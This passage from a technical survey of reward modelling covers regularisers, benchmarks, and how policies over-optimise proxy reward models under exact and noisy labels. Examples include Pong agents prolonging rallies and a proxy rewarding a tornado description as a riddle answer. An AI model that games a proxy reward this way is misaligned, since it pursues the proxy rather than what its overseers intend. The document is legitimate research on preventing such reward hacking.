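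- In-domain: other responses from the same 17 models to the training prompts.
- Prompt-disjoint: responses from the same models to new prompts.
- Response-disjoint: responses from four new models to the training prompts.
- Mutual-disjoint: responses from the four new models to new prompts.

A reward model's score depends on the length of its hidden state (its internal representation of the prompt and response), the length of the final layer's weight vector, and the angle between the two. Hong and colleagues found that the final layer's length stayed close to 1, while the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart and by increasingly uneven amounts. They argue that the uneven lengths of hidden states are the main cause of poor generalisation. To reduce this spread, they add batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation to the loss:

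λ × (average of all the scores in the batch)².

The table gives their results for the two 3-billion-parameter models. The first column of results shows accuracy, and the others show Kendall's rank correlation with the gold model, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Model and loss | In-domain | Prompt-disjoint | Response-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.848 | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
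| Llama, sum-to-zero | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 0.850 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Qwen, sum-to-zero | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

The added term made little difference in-domain and helped more on new prompts and new responses. The gains are modest, since a 0.024 rise in correlation means the model orders roughly one more pair in a hundred correctly. Among smaller models, the mutual-disjoint correlation rose by 0.014 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and by less than 0.001 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

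It is not clear why the term helps. Scores of 50 and −50 average to zero, so the term does not limit the gap between scores, and the loss still has no finite optimum. In Hong and colleagues' derivation, the term pushes each score in proportion to its own size, but the formula as written pushes every score in a batch by the same amount. They did measure a narrower spread of hidden-state lengths. Perhaps the term prevents all the scores from drifting up or down together, which the ordinary loss allows.

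They also tried a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches a set size and so tests the effect of unlimited gaps more directly. In the mutual-disjoint scenario, it helped the smaller Llama (0.513 against 0.507), hurt the larger Qwen (0.569 against 0.587) and hardly affected the other two. A loss that pushed scores further apart did worse than the ordinary one for all four models in every scenario. So pushing scores further apart seems harmful, but there is little evidence that capping the gap improves the ranking.

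Hong and colleagues then trained policies against the two versions of the larger Qwen reward model. The gold reward stopped improving about halfway through training with the ordinary version but kept rising with the sum-to-zero version.

For a larger test, they compared a published 8-billion-parameter reward model with versions they trained using the added term. With λ = 0.01, accuracy on pairs with subtle differences rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score hardly changed (70.1 and 70.0). They also trained a policy with a λ = 0.001 version. This policy's length-adjusted win rate was 9.02%, against 8.41% for a policy trained with the published model, and its responses were 39% shorter on average.

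### Overfitting without noise

The scores grow because the Bradley–Terry model assumes noise that the labels do not have, and it can represent a response that always wins only with an infinite score gap. The usual overfitting explanation does not cover this growth, since there is no noise to fit. Removing parameters does not help. In the one-pair example, the gap is the only parameter, and without it the model would give each response a probability of one half. After ten identical labels, the gap can improve the log-likelihood by up to 6.9, which is enough to justify keeping it under Akaike's criterion, where the penalty is 1. Part of the overfitting explanation still applies, because chance in the choice of training pairs affects how often the model misranks new pairs, and therefore how large its gaps should be.

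A Bayesian can keep the gap finite with a prior, but under the Bradley–Terry model more identical labels will still widen it. It may be better to compare noise models. Suppose one hypothesis is that the labeller always chooses the answer she prefers, which is equally likely to be either one. The other is that she chooses answer a with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The probability of n choices of a in a row is 1/2 under the exact hypothesis and 1/(n + 1) under the noisy one. These are equal after one label, but their ratio favours the exact hypothesis by 5.5 to 1 after ten labels and by 50 to 1 after 99. The exact hypothesis is also simpler, because it has no adjustable probability. Under it, the labels don't determine the size of the gap, so they give no reason to think the gap is infinite.

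Whether the convergence explanation applies to exact preferences depends on what the learner has to find out. If it only has to find out which of two answers an exact labeller prefers, one label is enough, and the growth of the scores causes no retractions. If it has to find out how strongly she prefers that answer, no method is guaranteed to succeed, because labellers with very different strengths of preference would always give the same labels. Kelly's theorem compares only methods that converge to the truth, so it doesn't apply to the size of the scores.

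## How reward models are regularised and selected in practice

Developers want training to produce a finite score gap, but they also want the reward model to rank answers that no labeller has seen. For this they use regularisers, which are additions to training that favour some reward models over others that fit the labels about as well. Two systems, one from 2017 and one from 2024, are especially informative because researchers tested both with simulated labellers that made no mistakes.

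### A reward predictor for robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a policy and a reward model together. The policy performed a simulated robotics task or played an Atari game, and a labeller compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour. The reward model learned from these comparisons, and its scores guided the policy's further training. A clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the labeller would prefer one to the other.

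The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and the final score was the average of their rescaled scores. The labeller was then asked about the clips on which the three networks disagreed most.

Christiano and colleagues also penalised the squared weights of each network, adjusting the strength of the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio above this range suggests that the network has fitted patterns found only in its training comparisons and needs a stronger penalty, while a ratio below it suggests that the penalty could be weaker.

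Finally, they assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips. If d is the gap between the scores, the predicted probability becomes

P(a preferred to b) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−d)),

which never exceeds 0.95. Unlike label smoothing, this does not give the gap a finite target. When one clip always wins, a wider gap still lowers the loss, which approaches 0.051. The assumption mainly limits the influence of pairs that the model gets wrong. If the gap is 10 in the wrong direction, the loss is 3.0 instead of 10.0. At a gap of 5, the pair pushes the scores back only about a ninth as hard as it would under the ordinary loss. This is useful if the label is a mistake. If the labels are exact, the mistake is always the model's, and the assumption slows its correction.

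The rule for setting the penalty still matters when the labels are exact. A network that fits every training label with very large reward gaps has a training loss of about 0.051. If it also misranks more than about 0.9% of the held-out pairs by very large gaps, the ratio of held-out loss to training loss exceeds 1.5, and the rule requires a larger penalty.

Christiano and colleagues used a flexible reward model, a network with two hidden layers, so that their method would also work for rewards more complicated than those in their robotics tasks. They acknowledge that a simpler method would have been enough for those tasks, where the true rewards were quadratic functions of the inputs. Their choice is close to Wilson's later advice to combine a flexible class of models with a mild preference for simple ones.

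### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. These tests used exact feedback from a program that compared the true rewards of the two clips, always chose the clip with the higher reward and declared a tie when the rewards were equal. Each robotics run used 700 labels and each Atari run about 5,500.

The failure they discuss most came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on almost indefinitely. The labels contained no noise, so the failure came from which clips the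 labeller had seen.

The tests of the other parts are less informative. The version "without regularisation" removed the weight penalty but kept dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The version without an ensemble changed two things at once, because it also chose clips at random, as a single network has no disagreement to measure. Christiano and colleagues show both results as learning curves and draw no general conclusion, but they report that choosing clips by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. No version removed the assumption that 10% of answers are random, so the effect of that assumption on exact labels remains unknown.

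Another test replaced the comparisons with each clip's exact total reward, which also shows how much better one clip is than another. In the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

They also compared simulated labels with human ones. In the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the exact labels to equally efficient. Noise doesn't explain the whole difference. In a task with a four-legged robot, people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked significantly better than the exact ones.

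### Perfect and mistaken teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) varied the labeller more systematically. It tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using simulated teachers that each differed from a perfect one in a single way. One teacher reversed 10% of its labels at random, and another chose with Bradley–Terry noise. A third declared a tie when two clips were nearly equal, and a fourth skipped a pair when neither clip was good enough. A fifth, short-sighted teacher made a systematic error by giving more weight to the end of each clip. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same perfect and mistaken teachers.

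Both algorithms did fairly well when every label was correct, and often badly when the teacher made random errors. On a difficult walking task, however, teachers who declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the perfect one, possibly because a perfect teacher has to choose between clips that are almost equally good, and the Bradley–Terry loss then pushes their scores apart. A tie sets the target probability to one half, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

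These experiments show that noise harms learning, but not that simpler reward models are harmed less by it. Lee and colleagues report testing only one regulariser against wrong labels, label smoothing, and it did not help. They suggest weight penalties for future work.

### Keeping what the language model already knows

Reward models for text inherit useful representations from a pretrained language model, but their added scoring layer starts with random weights. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that training through this random layer can distort the pretrained representations and make the model worse on unfamiliar data.

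Their remedy is to keep the original language layer next to the new reward layer and train both on the same hidden states. The loss is

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss.

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss for a preferred response y is

−ln σ(β ln π(y)),

where σ is the logistic function and π(y) is the probability that the language layer gives to the response. By default, β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. Suppose a response has 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the language layer gives each a probability of one half. Then ln π(y) is −69.3 and the text loss is 6.93, which adds 0.07 to the total. The preference loss on a pair that the model cannot separate is 0.69, so the added term is small but not negligible.

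Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on different amounts of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar sets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). The frozen version keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains only the new output layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

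| Training pairs | Version | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
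| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The text loss helped in every column and usually helped most on HHH-Alignment. An ensemble of three models gave smaller gains than the text loss in most cases. Label smoothing and a margin loss, which requires the preferred response to win by a set amount, helped on some tests and hurt on others. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.0 on RewardBench when trained with the text loss, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model with the same starting model and data.

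### A prior or a limit on capacity?

The model with the text loss has at least as many parameters as the ordinary one and can represent the same reward functions, so its capacity is unchanged. It is simpler only in the sense that it should take fewer changes to describe starting from the pretrained model. The text loss limits these changes only indirectly, because it measures how well the hidden states predict text, not how far they have moved.

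Freezing the pretrained model limits capacity. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model beat the ordinary one on HHH-Alignment but was worse on familiar pairs. With 400,000 pairs, it was the worst in every column of the table. The text loss allows the representations to change if the labels provide enough evidence for the change, and it did better than both alternatives at every size.

This is how a prior works, and the text loss can be read as one, just as the penalty on score gaps can. It differs from a textbook prior in two ways. The text loss uses the preferred responses, so it depends on the labels, whereas a prior is chosen before seeing the data. Its weight is also fixed relative to the average preference loss, so its influence does not shrink as labels accumulate.

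The benefit on familiar pairs fell from 2.9 points with 8,000 comparisons to 1.1 with 400,000, but on HHH-Alignment it was 6.8, 8.4 and 6.4 points at the three sizes. More comparisons from one source can make up for a missing prior when the test pairs come from that source, but they constrain the model's scores on other material much less. Yang and colleagues also found that setting α, the strength of the preference, between 0 and 0.1 worked better on the unfamiliar sets than either extreme. This fits Mingard and colleagues' warning that too strong a bias is harmful.

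They also varied the size of the reward layer. A single linear layer often, but not always, scored higher on RewardBench than a larger nonlinear one. Adding another layer raised some scores and lowered others, so having fewer parameters gave no consistent advantage.

The accuracy tests used ordinary labels, whose noise is unknown. For their policy tests, Yang and colleagues labelled 20,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, so the feedback was exact. They then used the trained reward models for best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. This gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 405 answers corresponds to about 5 nats. They also used the reward models in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty.

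With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the answers chosen by the regularised model had an average gold reward 1.5 above the starting policy's, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. In PPO, gold reward began to fall early with the ordinary model and the other baselines but kept rising with the regularised model. A margin loss and an ensemble that used the lowest of its three scores also helped, but less. So over-optimisation can occur even when every training label is correct, and regularisation can reduce it. When Yang and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, most reward models over-optimised more severely, but the gold reward with the text loss still rose above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

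### Adding ratings of separate qualities

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, train the hidden states on a different second task. One output layer learns from comparisons, and another predicts ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The loss is

preference loss + squared error of the predicted ratings.

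The two training sets need not contain the same responses. At the end, a developer can use either layer or an average of both.

To test reward models on unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained them on one collection of 80,000 comparisons and then optimised policies on prompts from Unified-Feedback. With 2-billion-parameter models, gold reward rose in PPO but fell in best-of-n selection under the reward model of Yang and colleagues. Under a method that separates quality from length, it fell in PPO and rose in best-of-n. It rose in both under the jointly trained model. Averaging two separately trained models did worse than the ordinary reward model in best-of-n, which suggests that the ratings helped mainly by shaping the shared hidden states.

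This is a hard test, but it changes the labeller as well as the prompts. The gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, while the training comparisons came from elsewhere. A reward model could therefore lose gold reward because it generalised badly, or because it correctly learned preferences that the gold model does not share. Model size also mattered. With 7 billion parameters, neither the ordinary reward model nor Yang and colleagues' jointly trained one clearly over-optimised, although the jointly trained model remained ahead.

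On familiar prompts, Yang and colleagues found that the gold reward kept rising during PPO with their method, but Zhang and colleagues found that with the same method it rose quickly and then fell. The labels may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues relabelled their 20,000 pairs with the gold model, while Zhang and colleagues, in their main text, describe their 20,000 pairs only as a sample from Unified-Feedback. If Zhang and colleagues kept the original labels, some would contradict the gold model.

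On RewardBench, a 2-billion-parameter model trained jointly on 40,000 comparisons and a set of human ratings scored 71.0, against 69.5 for the best version of Yang and colleagues' model. But the joint model learned from the ratings as well, so its higher score does not show that it learns more from the same data.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, joint training lowers the error of both layers in large samples compared with training either alone. The proof assumes that each layer has a best-fitting set of weights. Exact labels that the model can fit perfectly break this assumption, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them, though joint training may still work.

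### One pass over the data

A developer usually has several candidate reward models, including versions of the same model saved at different points in training. The simplest way to limit overfitting is to stop after one pass through the training data. During this pass, every comparison is new to the model, so its loss just before each update estimates its loss on fresh pairs. Later passes repeat comparisons the model has already been trained on, so the loss no longer provides that estimate.

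When the labels are exact, there is less reason to stop after one pass, because a second pass cannot make the model memorise mistakes. It can still strengthen accidental patterns in the choice of pairs and widen the gaps on pairs that the model misranks. But the ranking can also keep improving after the model has fitted every label, as Soudry and colleagues showed with an image classifier.

The best number of passes over the training data seems to depend on the training method. When Yang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, the loss on held-out pairs fell until the second pass and did not improve in the third. They considered training all the weights more prone to overfitting and used a single pass for it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also found that more than one pass can help, although the usual practice is to use one. Neither group compared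 exact with noisy labels, so their results do not show whether noise is why one pass is sometimes best.

### Accuracy and benchmarks

Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, but selecting a reward model by it can lead to the wrong choice. In the table above, the ordinary model trained on 400,000 pairs was slightly more accurate on familiar pairs than the model trained with the text loss on 40,000 (72.1% against 71.5%), but 5.3 points less accurate on HHH-Alignment. The difference on familiar pairs is also close to the sampling error, since an accuracy measured on 8,000 pairs has a standard error of about half a point.

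Test accuracy can also miss differences between reward models that appear in policy training. Hong and colleagues' sum-to-zero term, for example, hardly changed in-domain accuracy but kept the policy's gold reward rising. Label noise makes accuracy harder to interpret, because if a random 25% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model scores about 75%.

Benchmarks use pairs from other sources. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and most of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. In five areas, the reward model must pick the correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong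 should exceed the differences among the right answers. This tests the size of the scores as well as their order. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether a reward model can adapt to what a particular user wants. They start with four responses in different styles, such as a terse formal definition of armed robbery and a casual, wordy one. For each response, a language model then writes a request that this response answers best, such as one for a precise legal definition or one for a talk to teenagers. Each request also comes in two paraphrases. Across 1,097 sets and 24 reward models, the best result was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the right response out of four.

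Accuracy on pairs and selection from four responses put all eleven models in the same order in Zhou and Li's main tables, although Zhou and Li warn that high accuracy on pairs does not always lead to good selection. The choice of benchmark made more difference, and could change which model a developer chooses. Of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, the one built on Llama scored higher on RewardBench 2 (84.1 against 78.4), while the one built on Qwen scored higher on RMGAP (69.97 against 67.99 on pairs).

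Selecting the highest-scoring of many candidates also favours lucky ones. If 100 equally good reward models each have a 70% chance of answering any of 1,865 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 72.7% on average. Exact labels do not prevent this, because the luck comes from which questions are in the test.

### How well these measures predict policy results

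The most relevant test of a reward model used to train a policy is to train the policy and judge its outputs. This is expensive and requires a better judge than the reward model. Simulated studies can use the gold model as the judge, but developers in practice may need human judges.

The evidence on substitutes that need less compute is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench had become negatively correlated with policy results. The finding concerns only models near the top, so it does not mean that low scorers are better in general, but a developer would be choosing between those top models.

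Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results well. The scores are also useful for PPO but less reliable, because PPO results depend on how well the reward model and the policy match. Performance can drop considerably if the two come from different families of language models, so the highest-scoring reward model may be a poor choice for a particular policy. Zhou and Li's main results do not include policy training, so it is unclear whether a high RMGAP score leads to a better policy.

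The result of one policy test may not predict the result of another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar prompts, two of the reward models raised the gold reward under one optimisation method and lowered it under the other. A developer who plans to use PPO should therefore test with PPO, on prompts like those the policy will receive.

### What helped without noise

With exact labels, the text loss gave the clearest benefit. An ensemble and a margin loss gave smaller improvements in the same policy tests, and the sum-to-zero term improved ranking modestly. Christiano and colleagues showed that fresh comparisons can be essential, but their experiments leave it unclear whether their weight penalty and ensemble helped. The best evidence for multi-attribute training comes from data that were probably not exact by the gold model's standard.

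On the Bayesian explanation, a developer should choose a prior that suits the labellers and keep it even when their labels are exact. The text loss fits this advice well. It encodes the assumption that features useful for predicting text are also useful for judging it, which is plausible but has to be tested. The frozen model's poor results show that the assumption is only partly true, and that a prior that the data cannot override does harm.

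If the overfitting explanation is right, developers should use a weight penalty, train for few passes and smooth the labels, and could relax all three as the labels become less noisy. They would still need some regularisation while comparisons are scarce, because a model can fit chance patterns in which pairs were chosen. This explains why the text loss helped less on familiar pairs as the data grew. The overfitting explanation is less helpful for policy tests, where the policy produces responses from a different distribution. Label smoothing targets wrong labels most directly, but it had no consistent benefit in the experiments of either Lee and colleagues or Yang and colleagues.

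Under the convergence explanation, a designer would start with the fewest features that explain the labels, add one only when a comparison requires it, and keep collecting comparisons. The failures in Pong support collecting more comparisons, but every method that converges to the truth needs to keep receiving new evidence, even if it starts with a complicated hypothesis, so they don't favour simplicity in particular. None of these systems followed the rest of the procedure, because they all began with flexible networks. The researchers also measured the quality of the resulting policies or rankings, not how often the reward models changed their answers.

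## The same reward models trained with and without label noise

Before Yang and colleagues observed over-optimisation with exact labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Later researchers kept their design and added label noise, so results with exact and noisy labels can be compared directly.

### Over-optimisation with exact labels

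Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to make 100,000 exact comparisons. They kept 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

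best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how steeply the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the first one, chosen using data on selection from up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. In best-of-n selection, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) = 1.25, when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. That corresponds to d² = 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles both the peak reward and the d at which it occurs.

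Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so larger proxies did better only because their curves bent down less. So with exact labels and equal data, the models with more parameters did better.

In one of their examples, the prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34.

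More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 exactly labelled comparisons gave the same gold reward as training on them once, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially, so the improvement came from more answers rather than longer training.

### Two kinds of error in the proxy

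Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If an answer's proxy score is x above average, its expected gold score is above average by

x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

With variances of 1 and 0.25, the gold score rises by 0.8 for every point of proxy score. Optimisation then raises the gold score by less than the proxy score, but never makes the gold score fall. This error is in the reward model and can exist even when every label is exact, because a limited number of comparisons leaves the scores of other answers uncertain.

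Something else must therefore cause the gold reward to fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues link this kind of failure to β and the independent error to α. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately, and errors with a different distribution could also cause the fall.

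### How much a given number of comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for another. The policy sees M labelled pairs and picks an admissible answer. Its gain is the expected reward of that answer minus μ, and

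gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the policy's KL budget in nats. The part that depends on the data follows in six steps:

1. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, so on average at most 2pM of the compared answers are admissible.
2. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is the amount by which the best compared and admissible answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does.
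4. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those answers, where R is an answer's reward. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2).
5. By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of that quantity. The average of Z is therefore at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
6. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

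The argument for the KL part is similar. A policy that ignores the rewards gains nothing on average, and a standard inequality limits the gain of a policy K nats away from it to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. The smallest of these limits is σ√(2K).

Noise no longer affects the upper limit after the third step, which in effect gives the policy the true reward of every compared answer. Even exact labels provide less information, since they give only the order within each pair. The limit is the same for exact and noisy labels because it is too loose to depend on label quality, so the result does not mean that noise is harmless.

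With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and a KL budget large enough not to matter, the limit is about 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed data set can come within a constant factor of the limit. The labeller compares every pair in a small group of answers, about 774 answers if M is 300,000. Exact labels then reveal the group's full ranking. With noisy labels, the policy can rank answers by their share of wins, which averages out the flips, but the guarantee is much weaker. If the noise is on the same scale as the spread of the rewards, the proof's estimate of the loss from misranking is over 30,000 standard deviations at 300,000 comparisons, so it becomes informative only with far more data.

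### How far to optimise

The bound also suggests a KL budget. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. With p = 0.01, the budget is 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. Best-of-n selection reaches these values when n is about 34 and about 16,000. To use this budget, a developer would have to estimate p, which has no direct counterpart in real data.

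A budget also depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they suspect that this depends on the training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

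### Changing a third of the labels

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets contained more prompts. For every test prompt, they generated 8,192 answers, used the proxy to select from increasingly large sets of them, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any set size. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the answers using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

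The noisy runs used the same pairs, training order and initial weights as the exact runs. Only the labels changed, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact ones. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit of peak gold reward against √(ln M), where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy | Best-of-n, exact | Best-of-n, noisy | Tilting, exact | Tilting, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.947 |
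| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | not reported | 0.970 | not reported |

The peak grows roughly as predicted with both kinds of label. For the smallest proxy, however, a line in ln M fits about as well as the predicted √(ln M), with an R² of 0.990 for exact labels and 0.954 for noisy ones in best-of-n selection. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When scaled to meet at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests do favour √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

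These fits are limited evidence about the effect of noise. The height and slope of each line were free, so R² measures only the shape of the growth, and noisy labels could produce a lower line that fits just as well. Growth this slow can also make a large loss of information hard to see. If noise left each label with a tenth of the information in an exact one, 300,000 noisy labels would be equivalent to 30,000 exact ones, and the limit calculated above would fall only from 4.2 to 3.6.

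The experiment also uses the gold reward to find the peak, which a developer could not do, and leaves out how far the gold reward falls afterwards. Larger data sets also meant longer training, which complicates the results. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest data set gave the proxy one update and the largest gave it 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated comparisons suggests that new data matter more than extra updates, but that test used different models.

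### Do smaller reward models cope better with noise?

If small models were preferable mainly because they cannot fit random errors, adding noise should favour the smaller reward models. The fits above don't compare the height of the curves for different proxy sizes, so they cannot test this, but other experiments can.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. With 25% of the labels wrong, larger proxies still led to higher gold rewards, as they had with exact labels in the original study, even though each proxy went through the data five times, which gave the larger ones many chances to memorise the wrong labels.

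*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on human comparisons with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's. Swapping fewer than half the labels at random shrinks the best Bradley–Terry gap without changing which answer scores higher, so a smaller gap is not harmful in itself. Accordingly, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

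Policy results were more sensitive to label noise. When models trained on swapped labels chose from up to 64 answers, the gain in gold reward shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even then, the models' own scores kept rising. The gold model was trained on the original human labels, which were also noisy. The larger reward model was more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

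*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual loss of accuracy. Replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's average score on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) offers more recent evidence on size, from creative writing. A fixed 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge labelled about 22,000 pairs of stories. Judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters were then trained on these labels to name the better story in a pair instead of scoring each one. Each judge compared fresh pairs from a policy as the policy trained. Among judges that answered directly, larger ones produced better policies by the gold judge's standard, even when they were larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy itself. The pattern was less regular among judges that wrote out their reasoning first.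 These judges agreed with the gold labels on held-out stories more often than the direct judges did, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced policies with a lower peak rating.

None of these studies found an advantage for fewer parameters, with or without noise. But they don't isolate the effect of capacity, because the larger models also started with better representations from pretraining, or in Bayesian terms, a better prior. A small model can also rely on the wrong simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies policies trained directly on comparisons, found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when extrapolating.

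### Ensembles with and without noise

Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they do not share. In the earlier example, the proxy's error had a variance of 0.25. If five models had independent errors of that size, their average would have an error variance of 0.05, and the gold score would rise by 0.95 instead of 0.80 for each point of proxy score. If variance mattered only because of label noise, averaging should stop helping once the labels are exact.

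Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five proxies, combining their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were exact, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong.

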